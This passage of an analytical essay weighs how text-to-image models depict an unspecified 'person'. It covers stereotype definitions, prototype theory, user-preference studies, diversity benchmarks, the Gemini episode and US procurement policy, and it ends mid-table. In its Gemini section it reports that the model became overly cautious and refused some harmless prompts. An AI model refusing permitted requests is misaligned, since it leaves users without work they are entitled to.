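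Luo and colleagues' scale has a flaw, though, because it treats ignorance and discrimination as opposites. Suppose that the reference share for group A is 50%, and a model draws group A in 95% of pictures of rich people and 60% of pictures of poor people. Both figures are too high, so the score moves toward ignorance, yet the model associates group A with wealth. A model can have a skewed default and a stereotype at once, and a single score can't show both. All eight models leaned toward discrimination even though a strong default can mask it in this test, so the flaw strengthens that finding. But the test prompts always mention a trait, job or relationship, so Luo and colleagues inferred "ignorance" from consistency across contexts and never measured the response to "a person" alone.

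### "People are normally white men"

Someone who thinks the default is a stereotype can accept this arithmetic and still object that "people are normally white men" is a generalisation about a social group. If being a normal human counts as an attribute, a skewed default is another case of *P*(attribute | group).

Philosophers' and psychologists' definitions of stereotypes can include seeing a group as normal. Beeghly's *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* collects several. One defines stereotypes as the qualities people associate with particular groups, and another defines them as shared beliefs about the traits characteristic of a social category. Normality could be such a quality or trait. Beeghly's own definition, first published in 2015, is broader. It defines a stereotype as a concept, or an informational structure such as a schema that goes with forming and using concepts. Under this definition,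 a stereotype need not be false, negative or unfair, and a mental picture of white men as ordinary people could qualify.

The sentence "people are normally white men" combines the claim that most of the people in the pictures are white men with the claim that white men are seen as normal people. Only the second claim attaches an attribute to a group, and it doesn't follow from the first. Similarly, the chance that a red-haired person is Irish is quite different from the chance that an Irish person has red hair.

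An attribute such as "normal" is also hard to find in a picture, because no visible feature shows it. It is easier to find in captions, which may describe someone as just "a person" or as "a Black person". The attribute can therefore be defined as "described without mention of race". In the earlier invented training set, which was half white and led to a default that was 69% white, this attribute applied to 90% of white people and 40% of everyone else, so its representativeness for white people is 0.90/0.40 = 2.25.

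A second training set could also have 69% white people, but with no captions that mention race. A model trained on it would have the same default as the first, but the ratio would be 1 because the captions don't vary by race. The objection therefore holds for the first model but not for the second. Since both models would show the same mix of people in their pictures of "a person", researchers would have to compare the default with the mix of people in the training pictures to tell them apart.

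Wolfe and Caliskan's results for CLIP are effectively a measurement of this kind. The unmarked share for white people is more than nine times the share for each of five of the other six groups. The share for men is less than twice the share for women, and Hausladen and colleagues failed to reproduce that difference on the same photographs. So the reply has decent evidence for race and very little for gender. Even the evidence for race comes from a model that labels photographs, and a generator might behave differently.

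### How much depends on the word

Part of this disagreement is only about a word. People on both sides could agree on every count of Model 1's pictures and agree that the model needs fixing, yet still disagree about whether to call its default a stereotype, and no further fact about the pictures would settle that. The Oxford English Dictionary definition quoted by Bordalo and colleagues doesn't settle it either. It defines a stereotype as a widely held, fixed and oversimplified image of a particular type of person or thing. The default person is certainly an oversimplified image, but "a person" is hardly a particular type.

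On some definitions, however, whether a skewed default is a stereotype is an empirical question. With a representativeness ratio, it depends on whether the model, or the captions behind it, treat groups differently. On Beeghly's later account, it depends on the effects images have. Drawing on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, Beeghly describes cultural stereotypes as "controlling" images or ideas that regulate how people see and treat social groups. Most of Beeghly's examples portray the people they control, such as the image of Black women as sexually loose, which others used to justify violence against them. A default image of a white man would instead have to control the people it leaves out. This would be a modest extension of the account, since Beeghly says stereotypes can set expectations about what is normal for particular kinds of people, but it would require evidence that default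 images have such effects.

The choice of word also matters because many people hear "stereotype" as an accusation and take "not a stereotype" to mean that nothing is wrong. Beeghly discusses *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for unmarried mothers to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad. Justice Kennedy thought mothers plainly had a better chance of forming a bond with their children and concluded, "This is not a stereotype." Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype can be true of many or even most people and still be an unacceptable basis for a law. Beeghly agrees with O'Connor that accuracy doesn't stop something from being a stereotype, so showing that a default matches some population isn't enough to show that it isn't one.

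Calling the default a stereotype would not explain what is wrong with it. According to Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, Beeghly argues in a 2025 book that the wrongs of stereotyping are many and diverse. Anyone using the label would still have to say whether the wrong was insult, exclusion or something else.

Separate terms for bias and stereotype seem more useful than one term for auditing a model, because a single count can't detect both faults. The distinction shouldn't be too strict, though. Ferreira warns that leaving people out of pictures can strengthen stereotypes about who belongs in which roles. A developer who promised only to remove negative images of minorities could keep that promise while the model still produced all-white courtrooms, and people who saw enough of these images might come to think of judges as white.

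## The view that a typical-looking default is acceptable

A third view is that the default person may not be a fault, whereas people who call it a stereotype or some other bias agree that it is. A photograph of a person has to show somebody, so the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. The user could have described the person and didn't, which suggests that the details don't matter much to them. The sensible response is to draw somebody ordinary, and a user who had someone else in mind can add a word or two and try again.

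In conversation, people routinely assume that whatever isn't specified is typical. If a friend mentions a bird in the garden, we don't picture an ostrich, because the friend would have told us if it were one. Defenders of the default think that "a person" works the same way, and that an ordinary-looking figure implies nothing about who counts as human.

### Robins and penguins

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch gave this idea scientific backing in the 1970s. When she asked American students to rate how good an example of a bird each species was, they put robins near the top and penguins near the bottom. An older theory held that every member of a category fits its definition equally well. People are also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. Rosch pointed out that a sentence about birds perching on telephone wires still sounds natural if "birds" is replaced with "sparrows",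 but not with "turkeys". Someone who reads "bird" already has something like a sparrow in mind. Rosch called the best examples of a category its prototypes.

If categories normally work like this, a robin is a fair response to the prompt "a bird" even though penguins are birds too, and a typical person is a fair response to "a person" for the same reason.

Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the most typical members of a category share the most features with other members and the fewest with members of neighbouring categories. Robins are typical birds because they are small, have feathers and fly, like most birds. A typical human being, on this account, has two eyes and is of roughly average height. Most people in the world don't have light skin, and only about half are male, so neither feature makes someone a more typical human being. Rosch's theory is a good reason not to draw someone seven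 feet tall for "a person", but it doesn't support a white or male default.

A defender can argue that the default should match what viewers expect, regardless of what most humans look like. But what counts as typical then depends on the population. A face that nobody would notice in Oslo might stand out in Lagos, and a company with users in both cities may give them the same default. Ferreira made a similar point about technology conferences. A developer could adjust the default to the user's location, but that would concede that one default for everybody is wrong. The defender also assumes that current defaults are typical of some population, which is a separate factual question.

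### One picture or four

The argument from the likeliest reading doesn't depend on Rosch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the users who type "a person" would be happier with a picture of type A and 40% with one of type B. A model that always draws A pleases 60% of them. A model that draws A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases fewer:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

When each user sees only one picture, the best guess at what they want is always the more popular type, even if its lead is small. Reasonable guessing could therefore produce a default far more lopsided than users' preferences, which counts in the view's favour.

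This result holds only if the system shows one picture. If it shows four, two of each type, every user finds one that suits them, while four As still suit only 60%. The calculation also leaves out who has to do the extra work. Typing one more word takes very little effort, but the same 40% of users have to do it every time, and it helps only if the model then draws what they asked for.

### What 719 Americans wanted

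The best evidence for the view comes from a survey. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, compared three standards for the mix of men and women in generated pictures. Take ten pictures of chief executives:

- Under proportional equality, the pictures match the real workforce. About 10% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies are women, so one picture would show a woman.
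- Under uniform equality, five would.
- Under substantive equality, the system deliberately shows more women than men to make up for past exclusion. In the researchers' example, all ten pictures show women.

The 719 participants came from an online panel and matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. They first estimated 15 statistics, such as how many firefighters out of ten are men. Nine were included only to disguise the study's purpose. Each participant then looked at 11 AI-generated pictures for one of six categories. Each picture showed ten people, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten across the set, and the participant judged which mix was appropriate.

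The table's second column gives the average estimate of the real share of men. The other columns give the percentage of participants who wanted each kind of mix. "Common gender" means the gender that is actually more common in the category. The columns exclude the few participants who misjudged which gender was more common or thought the category was evenly split.

| Category | Estimated share of men | Same as own estimate | Even split | Common gender in the minority | Common gender in the majority, but below own estimate | Common gender above own estimate |
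|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 80% | 18% | 5% | 16% | 43% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 4% | 10% | 14% | 37% |
| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 9% | 12% | 29% | 18% |
| "Kindergartner" | 21% | 30% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 3% | 13% | 23% | 32% |
| Thief | 73% | 26% | 4% | 12% | 14% | 31% |

("Kindergartner" seems to have meant a kindergarten teacher, since participants thought that about four in five were women.)

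Very few people wanted an even split. In every category, the average preferred mix differed from an even split in the direction of what participants believed to be true. The smallest *t*-value for this difference was 7.31, and values above about 2 are conventionally significant. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average preference did not differ significantly from the average estimate. For the other three categories, the average preference was somewhat closer to an even split than the estimate was. The gap between estimate and preference was widest for chief executives. Participants thought 80% were men and wanted about 66%.

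Across all categories, 26% of participants wanted exactly the gender mix they had estimated, 12% wanted the more common gender to be the minority, and 5% wanted an even split. About half kept the more common gender in the majority but chose a number different from their estimate, and two-thirds of those differed by only one person in ten. Richter and colleagues treat the 26% as a lower bound because they suspect that some participants had forgotten which of their 15 answers was which.

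They also used regressions to test what predicted participants' preferences. A ten-point increase in the estimated share of men was associated with an increase of 4.5 to 7 points in the preferred share, depending on the controls. Men and women gave similar answers, as did people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes. Whether a category was mostly male or morally bad had no significant effect, but the test was weak because there were only six categories. The estimated effect of a category being mostly male was a 17-point increase in the preferred share of men, with a standard error of ten points.

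The answers that best fit the prototype argument came from the 14% of participants who wanted all ten people to be of the common gender, even though they didn't believe this was so in reality. Richter and colleagues think these participants wanted a paradigmatic example rather than an accurate crowd. That's plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the numbers. Since only a minority answered this way, the study supports matching reality much more than it supports always drawing the typical case.

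The word "real" in the paper's title should be "perceived", because participants estimated that women make up 20% of chief executives, twice the Fortune 500 figure, though some may have been thinking of smaller companies too. A system that matched the true figures would sometimes disappoint people whose estimates were wrong. If pictures also shape those estimates, a system that matched the estimates would partly be repeating what people had learned from earlier pictures. Richter and colleagues suggest studying such feedback loops.

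Nobody in the study saw pictures of "a person", but if the principle carries over, it counts against some current defaults. Most people know that about half of all people are women, so for a neutral prompt, matching perceived reality means an even split. In Balestri's audit, the Google model drew mostly women and the OpenAI model mostly men, so both fail this test. The survey is a good defence of drawing mostly male firefighters, but not of either default. It tested only gender, so it provides no evidence about skin colour.

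A preference also doesn't settle what is fair, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge. A majority might like pictures that leave other people out. This objection is weaker here because women also wanted most of the chief executives to be men, but the fair depiction may still be one that most users wouldn't choose. The researchers accept that developers could have good reasons to depart from users' wishes. They ask only that developers do so openly.

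### Glasses, lab coats and the Eiffel Tower

Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews, though their evidence is more limited. They asked 17 people in the United States what they expected to see from prompts such as "a photo of a French person" or "a photo of a manager". They then showed the participants pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core without revealing that AI had made them. One participant had imagined a scientist in a large white coat and huge glasses. Another had imagined a French person in a narrow street with a small café and maybe the Eiffel Tower. Participants often found the stereotypical pictures closer to what they had expected.

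The expectations participants described were mostly about clothes, props and backgrounds, and rarely about gender or ethnicity. Every prompt also named a nationality, a job or a trait. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about whom people expect to see when the prompt is just "a person".

People also don't necessarily prefer images that match their expectations. Barve and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite prompts to reduce stereotypes, so that "a Bangladeshi person" became a confident, smartly dressed person in a city. GPT-4o also filled in a checklist of stereotypes, on which scores fell by 51% to 69%, depending on the type of prompt. Participants showed no clear preference in 153 side-by-side comparisons. They chose the rewritten version 72 times and the original 66 times, and were undecided 15 times.

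One participant said that the original pictures of "a beautiful person", mostly light-skinned women, matched their idea of beauty, but they liked a more varied set better when they saw it. An expectation that changes so easily is a weak reason to keep a default. Another participant feared that such pictures would spread the idea that "a non-Hispanic white man is the ideal", which is close to saying that the default is a stereotype.

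The researchers give one good example in defense of typical pictures. A sushi chef in traditional clothing may simply be authentic, and a system that removed every such cue would make all cultures look alike. Their rewriting also cut the stereotype score for "a photo of a felon" from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures seemed to match the prompt less closely.

### The Gemini pictures

The best-known case of a correction going wrong came in February 2024, shortly after Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to make pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures often downplayed or left out white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image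 tool weeks after launch*). On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) attributed the problem to two mistakes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts that clearly shouldn't get a range. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts.

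Defenders of the typical default see Google's AI-generated images of Black Nazi soldiers as a warning. A developer who overrides what a model has learned has to decide when variety is appropriate, and Google got this badly wrong despite its resources. Leaving the default alone would have avoided those images.

Raghavan didn't draw that conclusion. He apologised for the historical pictures, but still thought that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want people of just one ethnicity. For specific requests, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", he wanted Gemini to draw exactly what the user asked for. The distinction is reasonable because we know roughly what the soldiers of Nazi Germany looked like, so a picture of them can be false, while there is no such fact about someone walking a dog. Errors about the soldiers therefore can't show that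 the dog walker should always look the same.

### What a diversity instruction does to history

The warning would still have some force if developers couldn't correct the images produced by vague prompts without spoiling those produced by specific ones. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this damage with a test called DoFaiR. Each of its 756 entries lists a historical event, a group of people who took part, and the races or genders that were actually present. GPT-4o proposed the events and took the facts from Wikipedia. Two human checkers judged about 93% of a sample correct.

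The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the faces of each group. They did this first with a plain prompt, then with one of two added phrases that encouraged diversity. A face classifier that recognises seven races and two genders recorded who appeared. The main measure compares the number of groups shown with the number really present, averaged over all the pictures:

divergence = (groups shown − groups really present) / (groups possible)

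A score of zero means the pictures were, on average, as diverse as the real event. In the study, the diversity phrases raised divergence by 181.66% and cut factual accuracy by 11.03%. The DALL-E 3 results make these numbers easier to interpret. Where a cell has two figures, there is one for each phrase.

| DALL-E 3 | Plain prompt | With a diversity phrase | With a diversity phrase and historical facts |
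|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, race | 19.0% | 28.4%, 31.0% | 15.0%, 14.4% |
| Accuracy on which races were present | 64.9% | 56.6%, 56.4% | 68.6%, 69.5% |
| Divergence, gender | 5.2% | 21.3%, 21.1% | 8.5%, 0.9% |
| Accuracy on which genders were present | 78.4% | 71.7%, 69.7% | 77.5%, 79.3% |

The 181.66% figure is the average of the four relative increases in divergence in this table. It is large mainly because the gender score started near zero and roughly quadrupled. In absolute terms, the average picture went from about 1.3 racial groups too many to about 2.1, and from 0.1 genders too many to 0.4. Stable Diffusion's gender score rose much less, from 16.0% to 20.3% with one phrase and 21.3% with the other. One of DALL-E 3's gender rows matches one of Stable Diffusion's in all four measures, which looks like a copying error, but the other phrase gave almost the same result.

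So the damage is real, but smaller than the headline figure suggests. Adding a diversity phrase to the prompt made DALL-E 3's pictures more racially diverse for 54.7% of the race entries, and in about a third of those, accuracy did not fall.

The first column is evidence against the view that developers can keep images factually accurate by leaving a model alone. Even with the plain prompt, DALL-E 3 correctly depicted which races were present only 64.9% of the time, and it usually included too many races. OpenAI's built-in measures to vary the people depicted may be partly responsible.

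The last column is a bigger problem. In that version, a language model first read Wikipedia passages about who had taken part in the event, then added what it found to the instructions for DALL-E 3. With this addition, both phrases gave pictures that were more accurate on race than those from the plain prompt, and about as accurate on gender. Developers can therefore avoid both a fixed default and false history if the system checks what the prompt is about.

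### Too little and too much

A test built only on historical events can catch too much diversity more easily than too little. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, built one called DivBench to score both. It has 60 prompts. Twenty leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", "CEO" and "human". Another 20 fix the gender, such as "pope" and "nun", and 20 fix the race, such as "samurai". The researchers made 100 pictures for each prompt and used two scores:

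precision = correct labels / labels that appear in the pictures

recall = correct labels / labels that should appear

Precision is low when the pictures show too much variety. If pictures of a pope include both men and women, two genders appear but only one is correct, so precision for gender is 1/2. Recall is low when the pictures show too little variety. If pictures of a farmer show only men, one of the two correct genders is missing, so recall is 1/2.

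All nine models except Adobe's Firefly had high precision. Firefly tended to add variety where it didn't belong. Recall differed widely, and most models drew far too narrow a range. Firefly had the highest recall and the best combined score for precision and recall. By this test, too little variety was a common failure in other companies' models, while the misplaced variety that made Gemini notorious was rare.

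Friedrich and colleagues also tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One pushed pictures toward a randomly chosen gender and race regardless of the prompt, which increased variety but also produced the same kind of mistake as Gemini. The other two first used a language model to identify the attributes the prompt left open. The better of these wrote the chosen attributes into the prompt, and it had higher precision and recall than both the uncorrected model and Firefly.

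A defender of the typical default could fairly object to the scoring. The test lists "human" among the prompts that should vary, so it counts a single typical look as a failure, and low recall can't be evidence against someone who thinks that look is fine. Some labels are also debatable. "Olympic medal winner" is listed as a prompt with a fixed race, which is hard to understand. The precision result doesn't depend on rejecting the default, though, and it weakens the claim that correcting the default has to cause distortion.

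### The US order on "woke AI"

The Gemini pictures later became part of the case for a US government policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its preamble criticizes a leading model for changing the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and America's Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them. It also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as a threat to reliable AI.

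The binding part is much narrower and covers only large language models that federal agencies buy. It defines a large language model as one that produces natural-language responses. These models must be truthful when users want facts, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

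In December 2025, the government's budget office issued guidance on how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. For tools that make images, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

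The order was still in force in late October 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. In May the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies must enforce the principles when they buy language models. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Defense Department, in a memo of 20 October, called compliance mandatory and supplied model contract language.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, set looser requirements. Its new contract clause mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer banned "partisan or ideological judgments", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, though the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". The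 clause took effect on 19 October. It applies to products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and formal rulemaking has not yet followed.

None of these documents defines a neutral picture of a person. The truthfulness rule can't supply a definition, since no fact determines what "a person" looks like. The neutrality rule, if an agency applied it to images, would seem to favour leaving defaults alone. It forbids judgments that developers build in intentionally, and a default picked up from training data isn't intentional in the way that an instruction to vary people is. Yet a company that knows about a skewed default and keeps it has also made a decision. The order leaves room for correcting defaults, because vendors can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing their instructions to the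 model. A developer that told users that vague prompts produce a range of people could argue that it complied, and would be doing what Richter and colleagues recommend.

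## The view that no single picture of a person can be neutral

A fourth view holds that no single picture of "a person" can be neutral, although people who complain that such a picture is biased often imply that the model could have drawn a neutral one. A photorealistic face has to show details that the prompt leaves out, so every default involves a choice that the user didn't make. On this view, the important questions are who makes that choice and whether users can see and change it.

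*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses prompts that omit details such as gender, age and ethnicity to study how diffusion models "implicitly decide" them. A network doesn't deliberate, so if anyone is responsible for the choice, it is the developers who selected the training pictures, tuned the model and released it.

The argument dates back at least to 1710, when the philosopher George Berkeley denied in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* that he could form an abstract idea of a man with a colour but no particular colour. Any man he imagined had to be "either of a white, or a black, or a tawny", and also tall, short or middle-sized. Berkeley was writing about mental images, but his point applies even more clearly to photographs.

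David Hume argued in *Of abstract ideas* that a single image of a man cannot represent all men by showing every possible size and quality at once, or by showing none in particular. But he thought an image of one particular man can stand for men in general if the word "man" also leaves us ready to think of others. For example, someone who pictures an equilateral triangle and then hears that all triangles have equal angles will quickly think of other triangles and reject the claim. So a picture of one man could fairly represent "a person" to viewers who readily think of other people. Hume admitted that this habit sometimes fails.

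*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It criticises models for assigning gender, colour and other properties "rather than staying neutral", and counts any attribute the prompt didn't imply as a hallucination. By that definition, every photorealistic picture of "a doctor" contains a hallucination, whether the doctor is a man or a woman. The paper's better complaint is that the prompt may *consistently* produce a man in a white coat. A model can avoid that by varying the doctor from one picture to the next.

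### Two ways to draw "a boss"

For Hutchinson and colleagues, a description and a picture each fit a range of scenes in a real or imagined world. "A boss addressing workers" fits scenes with a boss of any age or gender, while a photograph fits far fewer. They suggest that, other things being equal, a picture is better if it fits all the scenes that the text fits and no others. If *S* is the set of scenes that fit, their first strategy, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", aims for:

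*S*(picture) = *S*(text)

Their second, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", uses several pictures that together cover the possibilities:

*S*(picture 1) ∪ *S*(picture 2) ∪ … ∪ *S*(picture *n*) ≈ *S*(text)

The symbol ∪ means that the sets are combined. Under both strategies, the image should show everything the prompt specifies. If the prompt asks for eight tall buildings, a viewer should be able to count them.

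A model could draw an ambiguous boss by using a stick figure, blurring the details or turning the person away from the viewer. A stick figure has no skin colour or age, but it would need something like a suit or a large desk to identify it as a boss, which would also suggest an office rather than a kitchen or a building site. A boss seen from behind still has hair, clothes and a build, from which viewers may guess a gender. Even the viewpoint adds meaning, since film-makers use low camera angles to make people look powerful. A view from behind would also be of little use to someone who wanted a portrait for a brochure.

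Viewers may also fill in what a stylised figure leaves out. For *Black or White but Never Neutral*, Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2021) showed text messages with emoji to nearly 500 people, half of them Black and half white. According to the news site DIGIT, 56% of the Black participants and 63% of the white participants thought a standard yellow emoji was more likely to signal a white identity. When the emoji had a light skin tone, 80% of readers chose a white author. Yellow was therefore much closer to neutral than a light skin tone, though not completely neutral. Participants were guessing who had sent the message, so the result may not carry over to guesses about who a picture shows.

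Under the second strategy, a model would draw many different bosses. Drawing each one independently wouldn't guarantee variety, even from a perfectly balanced distribution. If men and women are equally likely, four independent pictures will all show the same gender one time in eight. The system therefore has to plan the set as a whole. Even then, four pictures can't cover much, since two genders, the seven racial groups in FairFace and three age bands already make 42 combinations. This strategy still requires choices, as Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge, because someone must decide how to measure diversity and which possibilities to include.

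If an interface returns one picture per request, its pictures of a boss may be diverse across millions of users, but each user sees one boss and no sign that there could have been another. A single picture can also offend in a way that a set might not. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that neither a portrait of a Black woman nor the phrase "an angry person" is offensive by itself, but returning that portrait for that phrase may reproduce a stereotype. A system that picks people at random will sometimes produce this pairing.

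They consider the second strategy more practical where a system can return several pictures, and suggest combining the two by showing varied faces alongside stick figures. They wrote a position paper, so they didn't test whether users would accept either strategy.

### Diversity with an explanation

Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, built an interface that explains why the people in a varied set of pictures differ, which the pictures alone don't do. They drew on agonistic pluralism, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's view that democracies can't eliminate struggles over meaning and should channel them productively. They thought Google's hidden correction in Gemini had imposed a standard of diversity on users without involving them.

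Their "agonistic" interface searches Wikipedia for pages related to the prompt and ranks them by how much people have fought over them, using a simple score:

controversy = total edits / number of different editors

GPT-4o then predicts what an "average person" would imagine and uses the 20 most contested pages to write descriptions that challenge that prediction. Each description comes with a small picture, a source and a reason in the form "you may assume…, but…". The user picks one and can edit it before generating full-size images.

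Shaw and colleagues compared this interface with three others. A basic one used the prompt as written. A "diverse" one silently rewrote the prompt to vary people's gender and descent, using what was reportedly a leaked instruction for DALL-E. A "reformulative" one suggested more detailed versions of the prompt. All four used the same image model. The participants were 29 students at one American university. Each chose a subject, such as "a Korean person" or "World War II", made a collage of ten pictures with the basic interface, and then tried to improve it with the other three.

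| Interface | Pictures replaced, average | Added pictures the user already had in mind | Added pictures chosen partly for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (first collage) | 98% | 26% |
| Diverse | 1.7 | 95% | 24% |
| Reformulative | 2.9 | 90% | 38% |
| Agonistic | 3.1 | 67% | 45% |

(The paper's introduction gives 28% and 48% for the diverse and agonistic interfaces in the last column, but the comparisons in the main text fit the figures shown here.)

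The silent rewriting was no better than the basic interface at getting people to choose pictures for their diversity, and participants felt less in control with it. Several found its pictures inauthentic. One said the racially varied figures in "The Chinese Communist Revolution" looked like modern people "slapped into the wrong time period". Participants could find similar variety convincing when it came with a reason. One participant making a collage about women's suffrage hesitated to include a picture of women who weren't white, because many American suffrage leaders had held racist views. The participant added the picture after learning from the agonistic interface that Black women had led suffrage organisations of their own.

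Shaw and colleagues conclude that people judge diversity by its context, and that factual accuracy is only part of what makes it seem authentic. This is plausible, but it rests on their interpretation of the interviews. The agonistic interface also used GPT-4o, while the diverse one used the older GPT-3.5, so some of the difference between them may come from better writing. Explaining an image didn't always persuade participants to use it, either. One participant making a collage of "an Arab person" saw a picture of a Sudanese Arab and said they would like to represent that identity, but left the picture out because it felt unfamiliar.

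It is also unclear how much this helps with neutral prompts. The students used "a person" only for practice. The subjects they chose had histories and disputes that an interface could look up, such as the Black suffrage movement, but "a person" has no comparable history to cite. The agonistic interface also depends on GPT-4o's prediction of what an average person imagines, which is another kind of default.

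### Setting the mix by hand

Varif.ai lets users directly set the mix of people in a group of images. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for ten pictures of a kind doctor and gets mostly old white men. The user types "ethnicity", and a language model suggests five labels. CLIP sorts the pictures under those labels, and the tool shows the counts as a bar chart. The user moves the bars to the proportions they want. The tool then picks labels at random in those proportions, adds them to the prompts and generates a new set.

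In a study with 20 people, Varif.ai produced more varied pictures than ordinary prompting. The researchers converted each picture into a list of numbers and measured how far each set of pictures spread from its average. The spread was 0.65 with Varif.ai, 0.45 with prompting alone and 0.35 for the original prompt.

When GPT-4o wrote the prompts, the pictures were more diverse than most participants' sets but matched the desired proportions poorly, especially for doctors. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4o was asked only for "diverse prompts" and wasn't told the proportions. Still, it shows that a system can produce plenty of variety without producing the kind somebody wants.

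Users could set the proportions, but the language model largely determined which groups were on the list, because participants kept 86% of the labels it suggested when the task didn't dictate them. In the researchers' example, the user has to notice that Native Americans are missing and add them. Some participants struggled to think of attributes to vary. The bar chart can also be wrong. For one participant, the tool kept classifying frogs as green, possibly because of the grass. And because each attribute has a separate chart, a set of images could look balanced on both gender and ethnicity even if all the Black doctors were men.

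### Partial pictures can still be better or worse

Even if every picture is partial, some defaults can be worse than others, just as a map that leaves out Africa is worse than one that makes Greenland too big, though every flat map distorts the Earth. Balestri found that two commercial models drew almost only white people. The claim that no picture is neutral is a poor answer to this finding, because the models could have drawn a more varied series even though each picture in it had to show somebody in particular.

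Defaults also differ in how easily people can notice and change them. *Playing Bias* (2026) argues that image generators "help establish everyday defaults" through details such as pose and costume, and proposes teaching people to read those details. In a fine-arts pilot, participants who compared paired prompts learned to identify consistent defaults. This skill is useful, but people who notice a default still have to get the generator to produce a different picture.

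*Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, a 2026 conference paper by De Groote and Riccio, examines how much work this takes. Ten artists and other creative practitioners used Stable Diffusion 3 to depict subjects they expected it to get wrong, and each could make up to ten pictures.

One artist asked for a female AI research expert and kept getting polished young white women. Adding "No white person" and "No glasses" didn't help. Specifying that the woman was Japanese changed who appeared, but it now seemed to be dark outside the bright office, which the artist connected with a stereotype about overwork in Japan. De Groote and Riccio call this a secondary bias, meaning that correcting one stereotype sets off another. Another artist asked for a tired café owner in Turin. The model often drew her smiling and posing when the artist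 specified that she was blonde, but unsmiling and absorbed in her work when she was specified as Gambian or Latin American. A third artist wanted a clothed gay man who wasn't muscular, and succeeded only after adding winter, mountains and several other details.

These are a few pictures from one model, and the artists were looking for problems, so we can't use the study to estimate how often secondary biases occur. The website also drew each new picture from scratch, which made small corrections harder than in a tool that can edit an existing image. The artists did have to do extra work, but De Groote and Riccio didn't compare how much of it different groups do, and several of the artists were depicting people unlike themselves. Still, if the choice is left to users, those who want somebody other than the default person have to do this work. That will often include people who want pictures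 of themselves or their families, if they belong to a group that the default leaves out.

An assistant could take over some of this work by asking a question before it draws. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as:

value = best expected result after hearing the answer − best expected result without asking

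If a picture of a family at breakfast is for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is more useful than one about the food. Researchers trained a language model to ask useful questions by hiding parts of a detailed image description and rewarding the model for recovering them from a simulated user. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the training helped users match a reference picture more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

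The formula has an awkward consequence when applied to identity, which the study didn't address. The smaller a group is, the less reason the assistant has to ask users what they want. If 60% of users want one type of person and 40% want another, asking also satisfies the 40% whom the best guess would disappoint, so the question is worth 0.4. If the split is 95 to 5, the question is worth only 0.05, and an assistant that subtracts 0.1 for each interruption will guess instead.

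## Whether the default matches the world, the training data or neither

The person a model draws by default could be typical of the world's people or of the people in its training pictures. Researchers can test both possibilities by counting what recent models draw.

### What two commercial models drew

Balestri's audit used four prompts that name no job, trait or activity, and ran them on the newest public versions of both models as of 28 January 2026. Balestri added "photorealistic" to each prompt, set only the image size and kept every image. Software estimated each person's gender, race and age. A separate program corrected for lighting, masked out features such as the eyes and lips, and measured skin colour on several scales, including the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest).

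| Prompt | Model | Men | Mean age | Mean Monk tone | Fitzpatrick III or darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.7 | 3.50 | 10.8% |
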